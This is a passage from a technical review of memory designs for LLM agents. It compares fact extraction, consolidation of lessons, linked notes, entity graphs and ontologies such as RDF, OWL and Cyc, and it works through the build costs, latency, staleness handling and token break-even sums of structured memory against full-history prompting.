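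Some systems extract facts from every message without waiting for a pattern. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, compared one such system with a search of the transcript, using the same models and all 1,985 LoCoMo questions. On the four categories that papers usually report, the fact-based system scored 71.4 percent and the transcript search 64.6 percent. Most of the gain came from questions about time, because extraction replaced phrases such as "two weekends ago" with dates. On the fifth category, where the expected answers were often long phrases, the fact-based system scored 35.9 percent and the transcript search 50.4 percent. Over all the questions, the fact-based system led by only 2.0 points, which could be chance. Extraction also lost detail. When someone called a novel gripping, for example, the system stored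 only that they had read it.

Consolidating what an agent learned from its own tasks looks riskier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Each puzzle requires working out a rule from a few examples. They then had the model write lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle, and its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 54 percent. Choosing puzzles the model had just solved exaggerates the drop, since some of those successes were luck. A repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles is more convincing. Accuracy fell from 55.1 percent after the first round of consolidation to 38.5 percent after the tenth.

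To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues changed what the model could do at each update:

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, without rewriting | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

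Banning rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. This suggests that rewriting was not the most damaging single step, although the researchers call it that. Early mistakes seem to do much of their harm by shaping later lessons. The model also pooled puzzles of different types and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Writing all the lessons in one pass kept the score on the 19 puzzles at 100 percent, so the damage came from repeated updates.

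Household tasks in ALFWorld gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory, 90 percent with all the raw records in its prompt, and between 58 and 85 percent with lessons distilled by existing methods. Lessons sometimes did better than raw records. On AppWorld, which tests the use of phone-style apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74 percent with one lesson-writing method and at most 70 percent with raw records. Stronger models' scores also decline, but later. GPT-5.5, with full control of its own notes, rose from 78 to 80 percent on the puzzles and then fell to 68 percent.

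Gentler forms of consolidation do better. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) groups similar memories into clusters and finds that a medium-sized store works better than the full one because it contains less repetition. *MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges only duplicate names. Its software proposes pairs of similar entities, such as "steel bottle" and "stainless steel bottle", and a model decides whether they are the same. The index then treats matching entities as one, but the stored records don't change. This raised accuracy from 88.4 to 91.4 percent on LoCoMo and from 70.0 to 72.6 percent on LongMemEval. The LongMemEval gain is about 13 questions from single runs, so it may be noise.

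### Linked notes, separate stores and the hippocampus

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the store of linked notes compared earlier with layered memories, also revises what it has stored. Its linked notes are based on Zettelkasten, a method of keeping notes on cards that refer to one another. For each new memory, a language model adds keywords, tags and a short description to the original text. The software then finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which to link to the new note and whether to revise their descriptions, keywords and tags in light of it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code makes two model calls per memory, one to write the note and one for the links and revisions together.

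Xu and colleagues switched off these steps in turn, using GPT-4o-mini. F1 on multi-hop questions was 24.55 with neither links nor revisions, 31.24 with links alone and 45.85 with both. The corresponding scores on single-record questions were 9.65, 21.35 and 27.02. A score of 9.65 is very low for a similarity search over annotated notes, so a weak baseline may have inflated the gains. If the benefit of revision is real, it need not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, because A-MEM revises only the descriptions around a memory and keeps its original text.

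*MIRIX* (Wang and Chen, 2025) follows the psychological categories more literally, with separate stores for episodic, semantic and procedural memory. It adds three more: core memory for facts that belong in every prompt, resource memory for documents, and a "knowledge vault" for passwords, addresses and other details that must stay exact. Each store has its own agent, and a seventh agent decides which stores a new message should go to. Separating the stores has practical uses, such as keeping passwords out of ordinary searches. But Huang and colleagues' tests of the newer version vary the index and the merging of names, so they do not show what the division into six stores adds.

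Procedural memory in MIRIX-2.0 consists of skills that a model writes from finished tasks. In tests with GPT-6 Luna, it raised average success in ALFWorld to 76.4 percent, from 69.4 percent without memory, while a rival method reached 73.6 percent. The gains came from tasks such as heating an object (47.8 to 73.9 percent), and success fell on simple pick-up tasks. Results varied widely between the three runs, so the lead over the rival is uncertain.

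HippoRAG is named after the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming memories of events. According to one theory, the hippocampus holds an index to memories whose contents are stored in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In HippoRAG, the language model plays the role of the neocortex and the entity graph plays the role of the index. Scores spread along the graph's edges from the names in the question. The designers of HippoRAG 2 also compare its step for filtering triples to recognition, the ability to tell that something is familiar, and its graph's mix of passages and phrases to the brain's dense and sparse codes. In their tests, including passages in the graph improved results much more than filtering triples did.

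### What the analogy contributes

The case for borrowing from psychology is that it suggests operations a database designer might not think of because an ordinary database does not need them. Examples are ranking a record lower when it has not been requested lately and drawing conclusions from stored records between requests. At least some test results support reflection and the merging of duplicates.

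There is less evidence for the value of forgetting. *FadeMem* (2026) lets memories fade at different rates and reports 45 percent less storage, but text is cheap to store. *Caching for the Future* (2026) describes a system modelled on scrub jays, birds that hide food and return for it. Removing decay from that system changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, though it cut a separate measure of generalisation from 10.8 to 1.9. Facts also fade in Edogun and colleagues' system, moving to an archive after 46 turns without use, or 206 if the software has already retrieved them ten times. Yet the system searches the archive for every question, and its ranking ignores the fading weight by default, so its lead over transcript search is almost no evidence that forgetting helps.

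Designers who borrow from psychology must also choose the numbers themselves. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), a memory's importance halves every 29 days, while in Generative Agents its recency score halves in less than six game days. The first system also removes memories that are too similar to others and shortens old ones in stages, first to a summary, then to a gist, and finally to a marker that the memory existed. People lose detail in a similar way, but unlike software, they cannot choose to keep an exact transcript.

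Critics add that the categories name the parts of a system without predicting which parts will help. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the growing number of terms, including "episodic" and "semantic", has made the field harder to follow. It instead sorts memories by use, into facts about users and the world, experience that improves problem-solving, and working notes for the current task.

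Complementary learning systems theory is an exception because it predicts that forcing every experience into general knowledge at once should cause interference, so the fast and slow stores should stay separate. Zhang and colleagues designed part of their experiment to test this. Agents that could choose what to keep mostly kept raw records, and they outperformed agents that had to consolidate at every step. The theory also implies that the slow store, which holds general knowledge, should be useful, but agents that could only keep or delete raw records did as well as agents that could also write lessons. Zhang and colleagues still expect that a store that never generalises will eventually grow too large to use.

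## Ontologies: fixed vocabularies and the work of maintaining them

A system that sorts memories into events, facts and know-how still needs a way to word each fact. An ontology provides a fixed vocabulary and rules for this, which somebody has to write, apply to incoming facts and keep up to date.

### Classes, relations and constraints

A class is a category, such as Person, Project, Company or City. One class can contain another, so if every Supplier is a Company, a search for companies will find Norcem even though the store lists it only as a supplier. A relation is a permitted kind of link, such as "leads" or "depends on". Its definition names the classes it can join, so a person can lead a project but a city cannot. Constraints are further rules, for example that a project has one current lead or that nothing can be both a person and a city.

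The basic web standard for writing all this down is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), explained in the World Wide Web Consortium's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026). An RDF store holds triples like those in an entity graph, but things and relations normally have web-style identifiers instead of bare names. Two databases that use the same identifier for Norcem can combine their facts about it, even if one displays the name as "Norcem AS". The consortium advises people to reuse existing identifiers where they can, because a vocabulary becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. One widely shared vocabulary is schema.org, which a group of search companies developed so that website owners could label what their pages are about.

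An extension, RDF Schema, adds classes and lets an author declare which classes a relation joins and whether one relation is a special case of another. If "leads" is a special case of "works on", a search for everyone who works on Atlas can return Tomas even if the only stored fact is that he leads it. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, can express stronger rules, such as "these two classes have no members in common" or "a project has at most one current lead".

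RDF Schema and OWL use these rules to draw conclusions, not to reject bad data as the checks on a web form do. If the store contains "Norcem, leads, Atlas" by mistake, RDF Schema software infers that Norcem is a person. If the store names both Maria and Tomas as the current lead, OWL software infers that they are the same person. It reports a contradiction only if someone has declared that they are different people. W3C has a separate standard for flagging bad data, SHACL (the Shapes Constraint Language). An agent with a handful of rules can do the same checks with a few lines of ordinary code.

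### What one rule does in the Atlas example

Suppose the store lists Maria as the lead of Atlas from 3 March, with no end date. In session 3, the model extracts "Tomas, leads, Atlas", starting on 10 June. Before saving the new fact, the software counts how many leads with no end date Atlas would have. There would be two, which breaks the rule that a project has one current lead, so the software holds the new fact back for a decision.

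Unlike Graphiti's check for contradictions, counting needs no model call and gives the same result every time. It does need time-stamped edges, because without them the software could not tell a current lead from a former one.

The count shows a conflict but not which fact to keep. If the message does not make that clear, the software can ask the user "Has Tomas replaced Maria?", which is a small burden if such conflicts are rare.

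The rule also works only if entities and relations are named consistently. If the store has separate nodes for "Atlas" and "Project Atlas", each may have one lead, and the count won't reveal the conflict. The same happens if the model writes "runs" for one person and "leads" for the other. False facts that break no rule also go undetected. "Tomas, works in, Oslo" is valid because it joins a person to a city, and only the original message shows that the city is Porto. If the company starts appointing pairs of leads, every such project triggers a false alarm until someone changes the rule.

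### The work that people do

Somebody first has to define the terms in writing, with examples. Otherwise two reviewers, or two runs of the same model, may well disagree about whether "leads" covers a colleague who stands in while Tomas is on parental leave, or whether a freelance designer is a supplier.

The company's other records then need to be mapped to these terms. A project tracker may have a column headed "owner" and a staff directory one headed "responsible". Someone who knows both systems has to decide whether either means "leads", since "owner" may mean the person who holds the budget. Software can suggest matches, but a wrong match repeats the same error in every record it imports.

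Reviewing doubtful facts is the maintenance task that never ends. Suppose an agent stores 2,000 new facts a week, the software flags 10 percent of them, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each. Reviewing those 200 facts takes 6.7 hours a week. At 12 triples per passage, as in HippoRAG 2's graph, only about 167 passages would produce 2,000 facts. If the reviewer has to open the source or ask Tomas, each fact could take ten minutes, for a total of 33 hours. As with expert review of goal graphs, checking only a sample saves time.

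The vocabulary also has to change. Suppose the company decides to distinguish technical leads from budget holders. Adding two relations is quick, but the old "leads" facts do not record which of the two each person was, so somebody has to go back to the sources. Researchers call this problem schema drift. *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025), a survey, describes AdaKGC, a system that adapts to a changed vocabulary without retraining its extraction model. That helps with new text, but stored facts still need relabelling.

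### Cyc, four decades of hand entry

The best-known attempt to write an ontology by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat wanted to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules, for example that people have to be awake to eat. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had taken a person-century of effort and produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written rules. At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about 12 minutes per rule, including time spent on software.

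*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff member would write this down in formal logic, then look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads". The staff also wrote related rules, such as that an animal normally has only one head and keeps it for life. A person checked every rule before it was added.

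General rules saved a lot of typing. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and it would have taken about a million rules to state separately that surgeons are rarely masons, doctors are rarely plumbers and so on. One rule about how occupations relate, plus a thousand of the form "surgeons are doctors", was enough. Most individual facts didn't need to be entered by hand, because Cyc could look them up in databases. This division of labour would suit an agent too, because a rule about project leads takes a few minutes to write and covers every project, whereas reviewing facts takes a few minutes per fact.

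Cyc's designers also had to change its basic design as they built it. At first they gave each rule a number for how certain it was, but they dropped this because it becomes unmanageable when dozens of people invent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They originally kept all the rules in one pool, and later had to tag each rule with the contexts in which it holds. One tool warned staff when a new statement seemed to contradict an existing one. Lenat and Marcus consider these warnings usually good, because staff could then assign each statement to the years in which it held.

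The rules could also catch errors in other people's data. Lenat describes a prototype that checked personnel records for errors such as employees hired before they were born or married to several people at once. The rule "a project has one current lead" is the same kind of check.

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus estimated that Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years of work and contained tens of millions of rules and other statements. Larger teams had generally produced less, because their work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, gives figures of 30 million rules and $200 million. Combined with the 2,000 person-years, these come to about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. Each new application needed further work, which began with interviewing experts and reading the customer's documents, according to a company representative in MIT Technology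 Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016).

Liu concludes that there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is more sympathetic to the approach, also suggests that Cyc may have had little influence because it was a closed system. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models so that each could check the other.

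The total effort spent on Cyc is a poor guide to the work an agent's ontology needs, because Cyc tried to cover everything. An agent that helps manage projects might need a few dozen terms, and its language model already covers common-sense facts such as barns not having heads. The effort per rule is more relevant. Even with experienced staff and purpose-built tools, a statement took several minutes to write and check, and the basic scheme had to change more than once.

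### Letting a model write the vocabulary

Language models can now draft an ontology. In *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (Feng, Wu and Meng, 2024), a model reads the documents and writes the questions that the store should be able to answer, known as competency questions. For the Atlas conversations these might include "Who leads this project?" and "Which supplier does it depend on?" The software extracts the relations from the questions and, where possible, replaces them with equivalents from Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain. It then extracts facts using the resulting vocabulary, which a person could review in an afternoon.

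*AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does not use a vocabulary fixed in advance. A model first extracts triples that join entities to entities, entities to events, and events to events. The model then writes at least three phrases for every entity, event and relation, at different levels of generality, a step the paper calls schema induction. For example, Tomas might be labelled "employee", "project leader" and "person".

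The result is a large collection of labels without rules. From the MuSiQue passages, the system produced 37,414 concepts, and links to concepts made up 933,330 of the graph's 1.2 million edges. At two minutes each, checking the concepts would take a person about 1,250 hours. The labels may help a search connect related nodes, but software could not use them to detect that having two current leads is an error. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may contain contradictions.

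The labels also didn't help much with answering questions. HippoRAG 2's search gave an F1 of 47.2 on MuSiQue with entities alone and 47.3 with events and concepts added. The events preserved more of the source text. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages, a small model answered 92.7 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly from event triples, against 65.1 percent from entity triples. This probably made little difference to the MuSiQue scores because HippoRAG 2 retrieves the original passages, so the reader model gets the details missing from the triples anyway.

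Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Wikontic*, borrow a vocabulary that already has rules. Their software takes 2,464 relations from Wikidata, along with the classes that each relation may join. A model extracts triples together with qualifiers, extra details such as a date. "In 2010, Christopher Nolan directed the science fiction movie Inception" becomes "Nolan, directed, Inception", with the qualifier 2010. For each triple, the software then proceeds as follows:

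1. It finds the ten Wikidata classes closest to each of the two things, and the model picks one for each, here human and film.
2. It adds the broader classes that contain them, because Wikidata may state a rule for all audiovisual works and not separately for films.
3. It lists every relation that may join those classes, and the model chooses the one that fits the text.
4. It compares the names with existing entities of a compatible class, and the model decides whether any of them is the same thing.

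Triples that still break the rules stay in the graph with a flag. About 3.5 percent broke them, compared with about 85 percent when the researchers removed the ontology step. In the review sum above, flagging 3.5 percent of 2,000 facts would cut the weekly work from 6.7 hours to 2.3. But the flag marks facts of the wrong form, which may not be the false ones. "Tomas, works in, Oslo" would pass even if it were false. Some flagged facts are also useful. When Chepurova and colleagues deleted them, the share of questions whose answer appeared somewhere in the graph fell from 96.2 to 93.8 percent, a difference of only two questions out of 80.

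The ontology step raised F1 on MuSiQue from 48.8 to 55.9 with GPT-4.1 mini. The qualifiers mattered more, since removing them cut the score to 39.4. In these tests, the reader model received only the triples, not the original text, so a missing date or an inconsistent name could easily keep it from answering correctly. It is less clear that the vocabulary would help an agent that keeps the original text and uses the graph to find it.

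### What the extra structure earned in IBM's tests

In *How Much Structure Should Agentic Graph Memory Build for Text Retrieval?*, Kashyap, D'Souza and colleagues at IBM (2026) rebuilt the AutoSchemaKG graph and compared it with a version without events and concepts, which kept only the entities, their relations and the links to passages. Both versions used HippoRAG 2's search method and the same models. On 250 MuSiQue questions, the full graph scored an F1 of 44.58 and used 42.3 million tokens, while the entity-only graph scored 49.91 and used 3.15 million. Kashyap and colleagues think the extra nodes added noise to the search.

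Building the full graph for 1,000 questions took 113.4 million tokens, 91.8 million of them for schema induction. The full graph scored 43.25, against 52.80 for the entity-only graph. This gap overstates the effect of adding events and concepts, because the entity-only system now also had an automatically tuned extraction prompt and a different reader model, Llama 4 Maverick. On the 250 questions, those changes had raised its score from 49.91 to 56.79. The smaller test gives a fairer estimate of the effect, although small samples were misleading elsewhere in the research, where one Wikidata-aligned graph scored 60.26 on 250 questions and 52.09 on 1,000.

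The Wikidata-aligned graphs use Wikontic's construction method and the same search method as the entity-only graph. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reader. Token counts cover both building the graph and answering the questions.

| Test | Entity-only F1 | Tokens (millions) | Wikidata-aligned F1 | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
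| MuSiQue | 59.68 | 13.8 | 58.66 | 185.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79.83 | 8.5 | 83.03 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA | 79.68 | 12.1 | 81.65 | 97.3 |

Wikidata alignment added 3.20 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.97 on HotpotQA, at about eight times the cost, but brought no gain on MuSiQue. 2WikiMultiHopQA draws partly on Wikidata, so a graph that uses Wikidata's relations should have an advantage there. On MuSiQue, the aligned graph did better on questions that join two facts (70.22 against 66.11) but much worse on those that join three (51.98 against 62.00).

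The one-point gap on MuSiQue could be chance, since Kashyap and colleagues ran no significance tests. They had also tuned the entity-only prompt on MuSiQue questions, which may have favoured that graph. Part of the cost difference arises because they counted the cost of a separate Wikidata-aligned graph for each question, so a paragraph that came up for several questions was counted each time, while the entity-only system processed each paragraph once. The aligned graph was still far more expensive, because its pipeline calls a model several times for each triple.

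Giving the reader model the aligned triples without the passages did worse than using the same graph to find passages. F1 fell to 54.48 on MuSiQue, 74.45 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 73.86 on HotpotQA. This is consistent with GAAMA's tests, where complete statements beat bare triples.

The IBM researchers also tested a less structured design, a compiled wiki. It follows a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model turns the source documents into a set of linked articles. Llama 3.3 wrote 3,466 articles for the 250 MuSiQue questions. The best version, which let a model move through category pages and links, scored an F1 of 39.11, more than ten points below the entity-only graph. A simple keyword search over the same articles scored 38.8 and used about one-eighteenth as many tokens. Putting as much of the wiki as would fit into the prompt scored 7.4 on the first 80 questions,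 and the researchers then abandoned that approach. With no documents, the reader model scored 25.4.

LinearRAG, the cheapest design, builds its graph without a language model and scored an F1 of just over 30 on the 1,000 questions. Its answers were better than this score suggests, because it tended to answer in full sentences, which F1 penalises.

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that memory without a graph is inadequate for multi-hop questions. Their results support this for a rewritten wiki, but they do not report results for plain search of the original passages. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the best plain search scored 45.7 on MuSiQue, close to the full graph's 47.3.

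All of these tests measure question answering over fixed collections of text, where no new passage replaces an old one, so a rule like "a project has one current lead" has almost no conflicts to catch. F1 also doesn't measure whether a store is free of contradictions or whether an auditor can trace an answer back to its source. To measure the benefit of such rules, researchers would have to feed agents a stream of changing facts, then count the conflicts each agent catches and the hours people spend resolving them. Meanwhile, a designer can limit the work by writing rules only for relations where a conflict would do serious damage, such as who leads a project or who may approve a payment, and leaving everything else in ordinary sentences.

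## What structured memory costs to build and to query

People spend time reviewing facts and maintaining an ontology, but most of the other costs of structured memory are for computing. They come from construction (the write path), storage, retrieval, answering and the upkeep of old records. In plain retrieval, almost all of the cost comes from answering. Structured systems use more computing for construction, and often for retrieval too, to shorten prompts or improve answers.

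### Ten systems on the same hardware

In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) ran ten memory systems and recorded model calls, time and GPU power separately for construction, retrieval and answering. Their main test was a version of LongMemEval with five histories of about 360,000 tokens each and 60 questions per history. They fed in the histories 4,096 tokens at a time and retrieved at most ten records per question. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, ran both the language model, Qwen3-32B, and a small embedding model. The figures in the table include both building the memory and answering all 300 questions. The table omits the tenth system, which puts the whole history in the prompt.

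| System | Correct answers (%) | Total time | Model calls | Energy per correct answer (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.0 | 16 min | 300 | 4.1 |
| GraphRAG | 46.0 | 1.8 h | 3,215 | 15.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 44.3 | 44 min | 2,743 | 10.1 |
| A-Mem | 42.7 | 11.8 h | 19,230 | 116.1 |
| Embedding search | 39.8 | 14 min | 610 | 4.1 |
| SimpleMem | 36.0 | 3.9 h | 4,447 | 50.7 |
| Mem0 | 32.0 | 4.0 h | 4,538 | 50.8 |
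| Letta | 27.7 | 14.4 h | 18,394 | 185.9 |
| MIRIX | 20.0 | 6.0 h | 7,655 | 144.6 |

The two plain search methods built their indexes in under a minute, so they used nearly all their time and energy to answer questions. Most of the others used more energy to build their memory than to answer all 300 questions. Mem0 used nine times as much energy to build its memory of one history as keyword search used to index that history and answer its 60 questions.

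Most of the tokens used in construction are input, because the model reads a long chunk and writes only a short list of facts or triples. In the median system, output made up only 4.6 percent of the construction tokens. Construction time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. HippoRAG 2 can extract triples from many chunks independently and embeds about 510 texts per call. Mem0 has to embed each fact, look up similar memories and decide what to do before it moves on, so the GPU sits mostly idle. When Omri and colleagues built ten memories at once on the same hardware, throughput rose by a factor of 9.6 with Mem0 and 1.4 with HippoRAG 2. A service with many users can therefore use much of the GPU time that Mem0 leaves idle in a single-user test.

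### How many tokens construction takes

In *MemCode*, a paper on their own system of the same name, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens that GPT-4o-mini used to build memory from the standard LongMemEval histories. Each history has about 115,000 tokens.

| System | Construction tokens per history | Multiple of the history's length | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 2.99 million | 26 | 2,938 | 2.2 h |
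| A-Mem | 1.61 million | 14 | 987 | 1.4 h |
| Mem0 | 1.15 million | 10 | 812 | 1.2 h |
| MemCode | 0.32 million | 2.8 | 249 | 74 s |
| LightMem | 0.03 million | 0.25 | 18 | 4.7 min |

LightMem uses few tokens because it compresses the conversation in batches. MemCode uses eleven times as many tokens but finishes sooner because its calls run in parallel.

Published token counts for building the same system's memory can differ about thirtyfold. On LoCoMo, Li and colleagues measured 1.69 million tokens to build Mem0's memory of one conversation. *MemORAI* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured about 2,000 tokens per session, or about 55,000 for a conversation of 27 sessions. Li and colleagues fed in the conversation turn by turn, and Mem0 made about 1,600 model calls per conversation, which probably explains most of the gap. Comparing token counts therefore requires knowing how much text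 the system received at a time.

Pham and colleagues' own system, MemORAI, builds a richer graph. It splits each session into topics, keeps the messages that reveal something about the user, summarises the rest, and extracts entities and triples with pointers to the turns they came from. This takes about 13,300 tokens per LoCoMo session, and the average session has about 740, so MemORAI processes 18 tokens for every token of conversation. In the same test, A-Mem processed 31 and Mem0 about three, with or without its graph. Schema induction, as in the IBM tests, can multiply token use again.

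### The smallest model that can do the building

An operator can save money by building the memory with a smaller model than the one that answers questions. Omri and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and tried a range of builders, down to Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough for a phone. GraphRAG's accuracy stayed at 47 to 48 percent with every builder. Mem0, SimpleMem and A-Mem lost accuracy gradually as the builder shrank. MIRIX failed completely with Qwen3-1.7B because it builds memory through tool calls, and if the builder can't format them correctly, the store holds nothing the answering model can use.

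Formatting can also go wrong with larger models. With the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, Pham and colleagues found that 74 percent of A-Mem's structured outputs were unusable, compared with 2 to 4 percent of MemORAI's. Most of these failures came from a missing bracket or a stray quotation mark. Omri and colleagues gave A-Mem plain-text prompts when they ran it on local models. A system that does badly when a cheap model builds its memory may only need a simpler output format. An operator can find this out by checking a few hundred outputs before building the whole store.

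### Storage and growth

Disk space is the smallest of these costs. For a history of a million tokens, HippoRAG 2 used about 62 megabytes, Mem0 about 12 and embedding search about 7. HippoRAG 2 would therefore need 6.2 terabytes for 100,000 users. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a common price for cloud storage, storing that much would cost about $124 a month. Indexes held in fast memory cost much more.

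Growth in model use matters more. Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX compare new messages with what they stored earlier, so each addition uses more tokens as the store grows. Omri and colleagues found that Letta's token use climbed steeply once the history passed 256,000 tokens. None of the ten systems deletes old records by default. Retrieval time, however, barely changed as the store grew.

### The wait for an answer

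On identical hardware, the wait before an answer began ranged from about 0.1 seconds with Mem0 to 22.6 seconds with SimpleMem. Most of the difference comes from the number of model calls made before the answer. Mem0 embeds the question and looks up the closest facts. SimpleMem has the model plan the search, searches in several ways, and may use the model to decide whether to search again. GPT-4.1-mini took about 38 seconds per question when it read the whole history through OpenAI's service.

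Average response times don't show how long the slowest answers take. The slowest 5% took at least 1.3 times as long as the median with plain search, 1.6 times with HippoRAG 2 (which follows a fixed sequence of steps), 3.9 times with Letta and 5.9 times with GraphRAG. When a model decides how long to keep searching, only a cap on the number of steps can limit the wait.

Search is fast when it doesn't call a language model. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured about 0.1 milliseconds for a keyword search and 18 milliseconds for an embedding search, and the reader model took far longer than either to process the retrieved text. Model calls during retrieval also use tokens. In *From Memory Hits to Answerable Evidence* (2026), building the memory took 14.07 million tokens and answering the questions took 12.65 million, of which 10.55 million were used to choose and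 rank records.

### When sessions arrive faster than memory is built

Most tests build the whole memory before asking any questions, so they don't show whether indexing can keep up with new sessions. Omri and colleagues replayed 20 physics tasks from MemoryArena, a test in which later sessions depend on the results of earlier ones, with a new session every five seconds. Keyword search indexes a session in about a millisecond. Mem0 and MIRIX take about ten seconds, and the slowest sessions take more than 100 seconds because they trigger several rounds of merging.

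If each session takes ten seconds to store and a new one arrives every five seconds, the software will have stored only ten of the 20 sessions that arrive in the first 100 seconds, and the backlog will keep growing as long as sessions arrive at that rate. The operator can make the agent, and therefore the user, wait until the store is up to date, or let the agent answer from stale records. In the second case, a user who reports that Tomas has taken over Atlas and immediately asks who leads it may be told "Maria".

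One person wouldn't start a new chat every five seconds, but an agent working through short subtasks might, and so might many users sharing a server. Until the structured records are ready, the system could put the raw text of unprocessed sessions in the prompt or index it by keyword, though Omri and colleagues did not test this. MemCode reduces the delay by writing simple facts immediately and merging them in the background.

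### Keeping the records correct

Closing an outdated fact can take almost no computation. Deng and Sinchaisri's reference system gives each fact a key that names a thing and one of its properties, such as "Atlas, lead". When a new value arrives with the same key, the software closes the old one without calling a model. In 1,200 test queries about facts that often changed, no prompt contained an outdated value. When the software ignored the keys, 70.3 percent of prompts contained one, usually alongside the current value.

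Giving every update the right key is difficult. When Deng and Sinchaisri made the software miss 20 percent of the matches, 37 percent of prompts contained an outdated value. When it wrongly merged 20 percent of the updates into another fact's key, 22.5 percent of queries lost the current value. On LongMemEval, where the software was not given a list of properties, it recognised at most 6.2 percent of the matches it should have found. An ontology supplies such a list, so a small ontology may be most useful for upkeep.

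An outdated record can worsen answers even when the current one ranks first. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of how memory systems handle changing facts, two set-ups ranked the same record first for every query. When the prompt did not show dates, the reader model's answer scores still differed by at least 29.5 points between the two.

### How many questions it takes to pay for the building

Let B be the number of tokens that construction takes, f the tokens the reader model reads per question with the full history, and s the tokens it reads with structured memory. After n questions, the full-history approach has used nf tokens and the structured memory has used B + ns. The two are equal when

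n = B / (f − s)

If a system uses 1.8 million tokens to build a memory from a 360,000-token history, and each question then takes 5,000 tokens, n = 1,800,000 / 355,000, or about 5.1. The memory therefore uses fewer total tokens than rereading the full history from the sixth question on. When s is small compared with f, the break-even point is roughly the construction tokens divided by the history length. By that estimate, MemoryOS would need 26 or 27 questions to break even on LongMemEval, while LightMem would break even on the first.

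If the alternative is plain retrieval that also reads 5,000 tokens per question, f − s is zero and the tokens used to build the structure are never recovered. Over 60 questions, the 1.8 million build tokens add 30,000 per question, six times what plain retrieval reads. The only possible benefit is better answers. If structure raised accuracy by five percentage points, it would produce three more correct answers over those 60 questions, and each would take 600,000 build tokens. Each extra correct answer would cost $4.80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $8 per million tokens, or 30 cents with a small model at 50 cents per million. Either price could be reasonable for a question about a contract, but neither is reasonable for a film recommendation.

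### How prompt caching changes the sum

The formula gives every token the same price, but prompt caching makes the full history much cheaper to process after the first question. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists prices from January 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic charged a tenth of the usual input price for cached text on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also charged 25 percent extra to put text in the cache. Google charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour of storage, or $1.62 an hour for a 360,000-token history.

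If c is the cached price as a fraction of the full price, the first question costs f and later ones cost cf. Leaving out the surcharges, the break-even point becomes

n = (B − (1 − c)f) / (cf − s)

With c = 0.1, the memory in the example becomes cheaper at the 48th question, compared with the sixth without caching. With the 95 percent discount on GPT-6.2 Astra, it becomes cheaper at the 113th. A memory never pays for itself if cf is smaller than s and building it costs more than reading the history once. With c = 0.1 and s = 5,000, cf is smaller than s for any history under 50,000 tokens, which includes every LoCoMo conversation.

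Memory pays off sooner when a cheaper model builds it. If the builder's price is a fifth of the reader's, B counts as only 360,000 tokens, and the memory pays off at the second question even with c = 0.1. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a cheaper builder, and their break-even point varied little with history length, from 13 questions at 30,000 tokens to about ten at 100,000 and 9 at 500,000. However, their memory was much less accurate than the full history, answering 49.0 percent of LongMemEval questions correctly, against 82.4 percent for the same reader model with the full history.

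The discount also applies only if questions arrive while the text is still in the cache. Someone who asks one question a day will usually pay full price for the history each time, which brings the break-even point back to about six.

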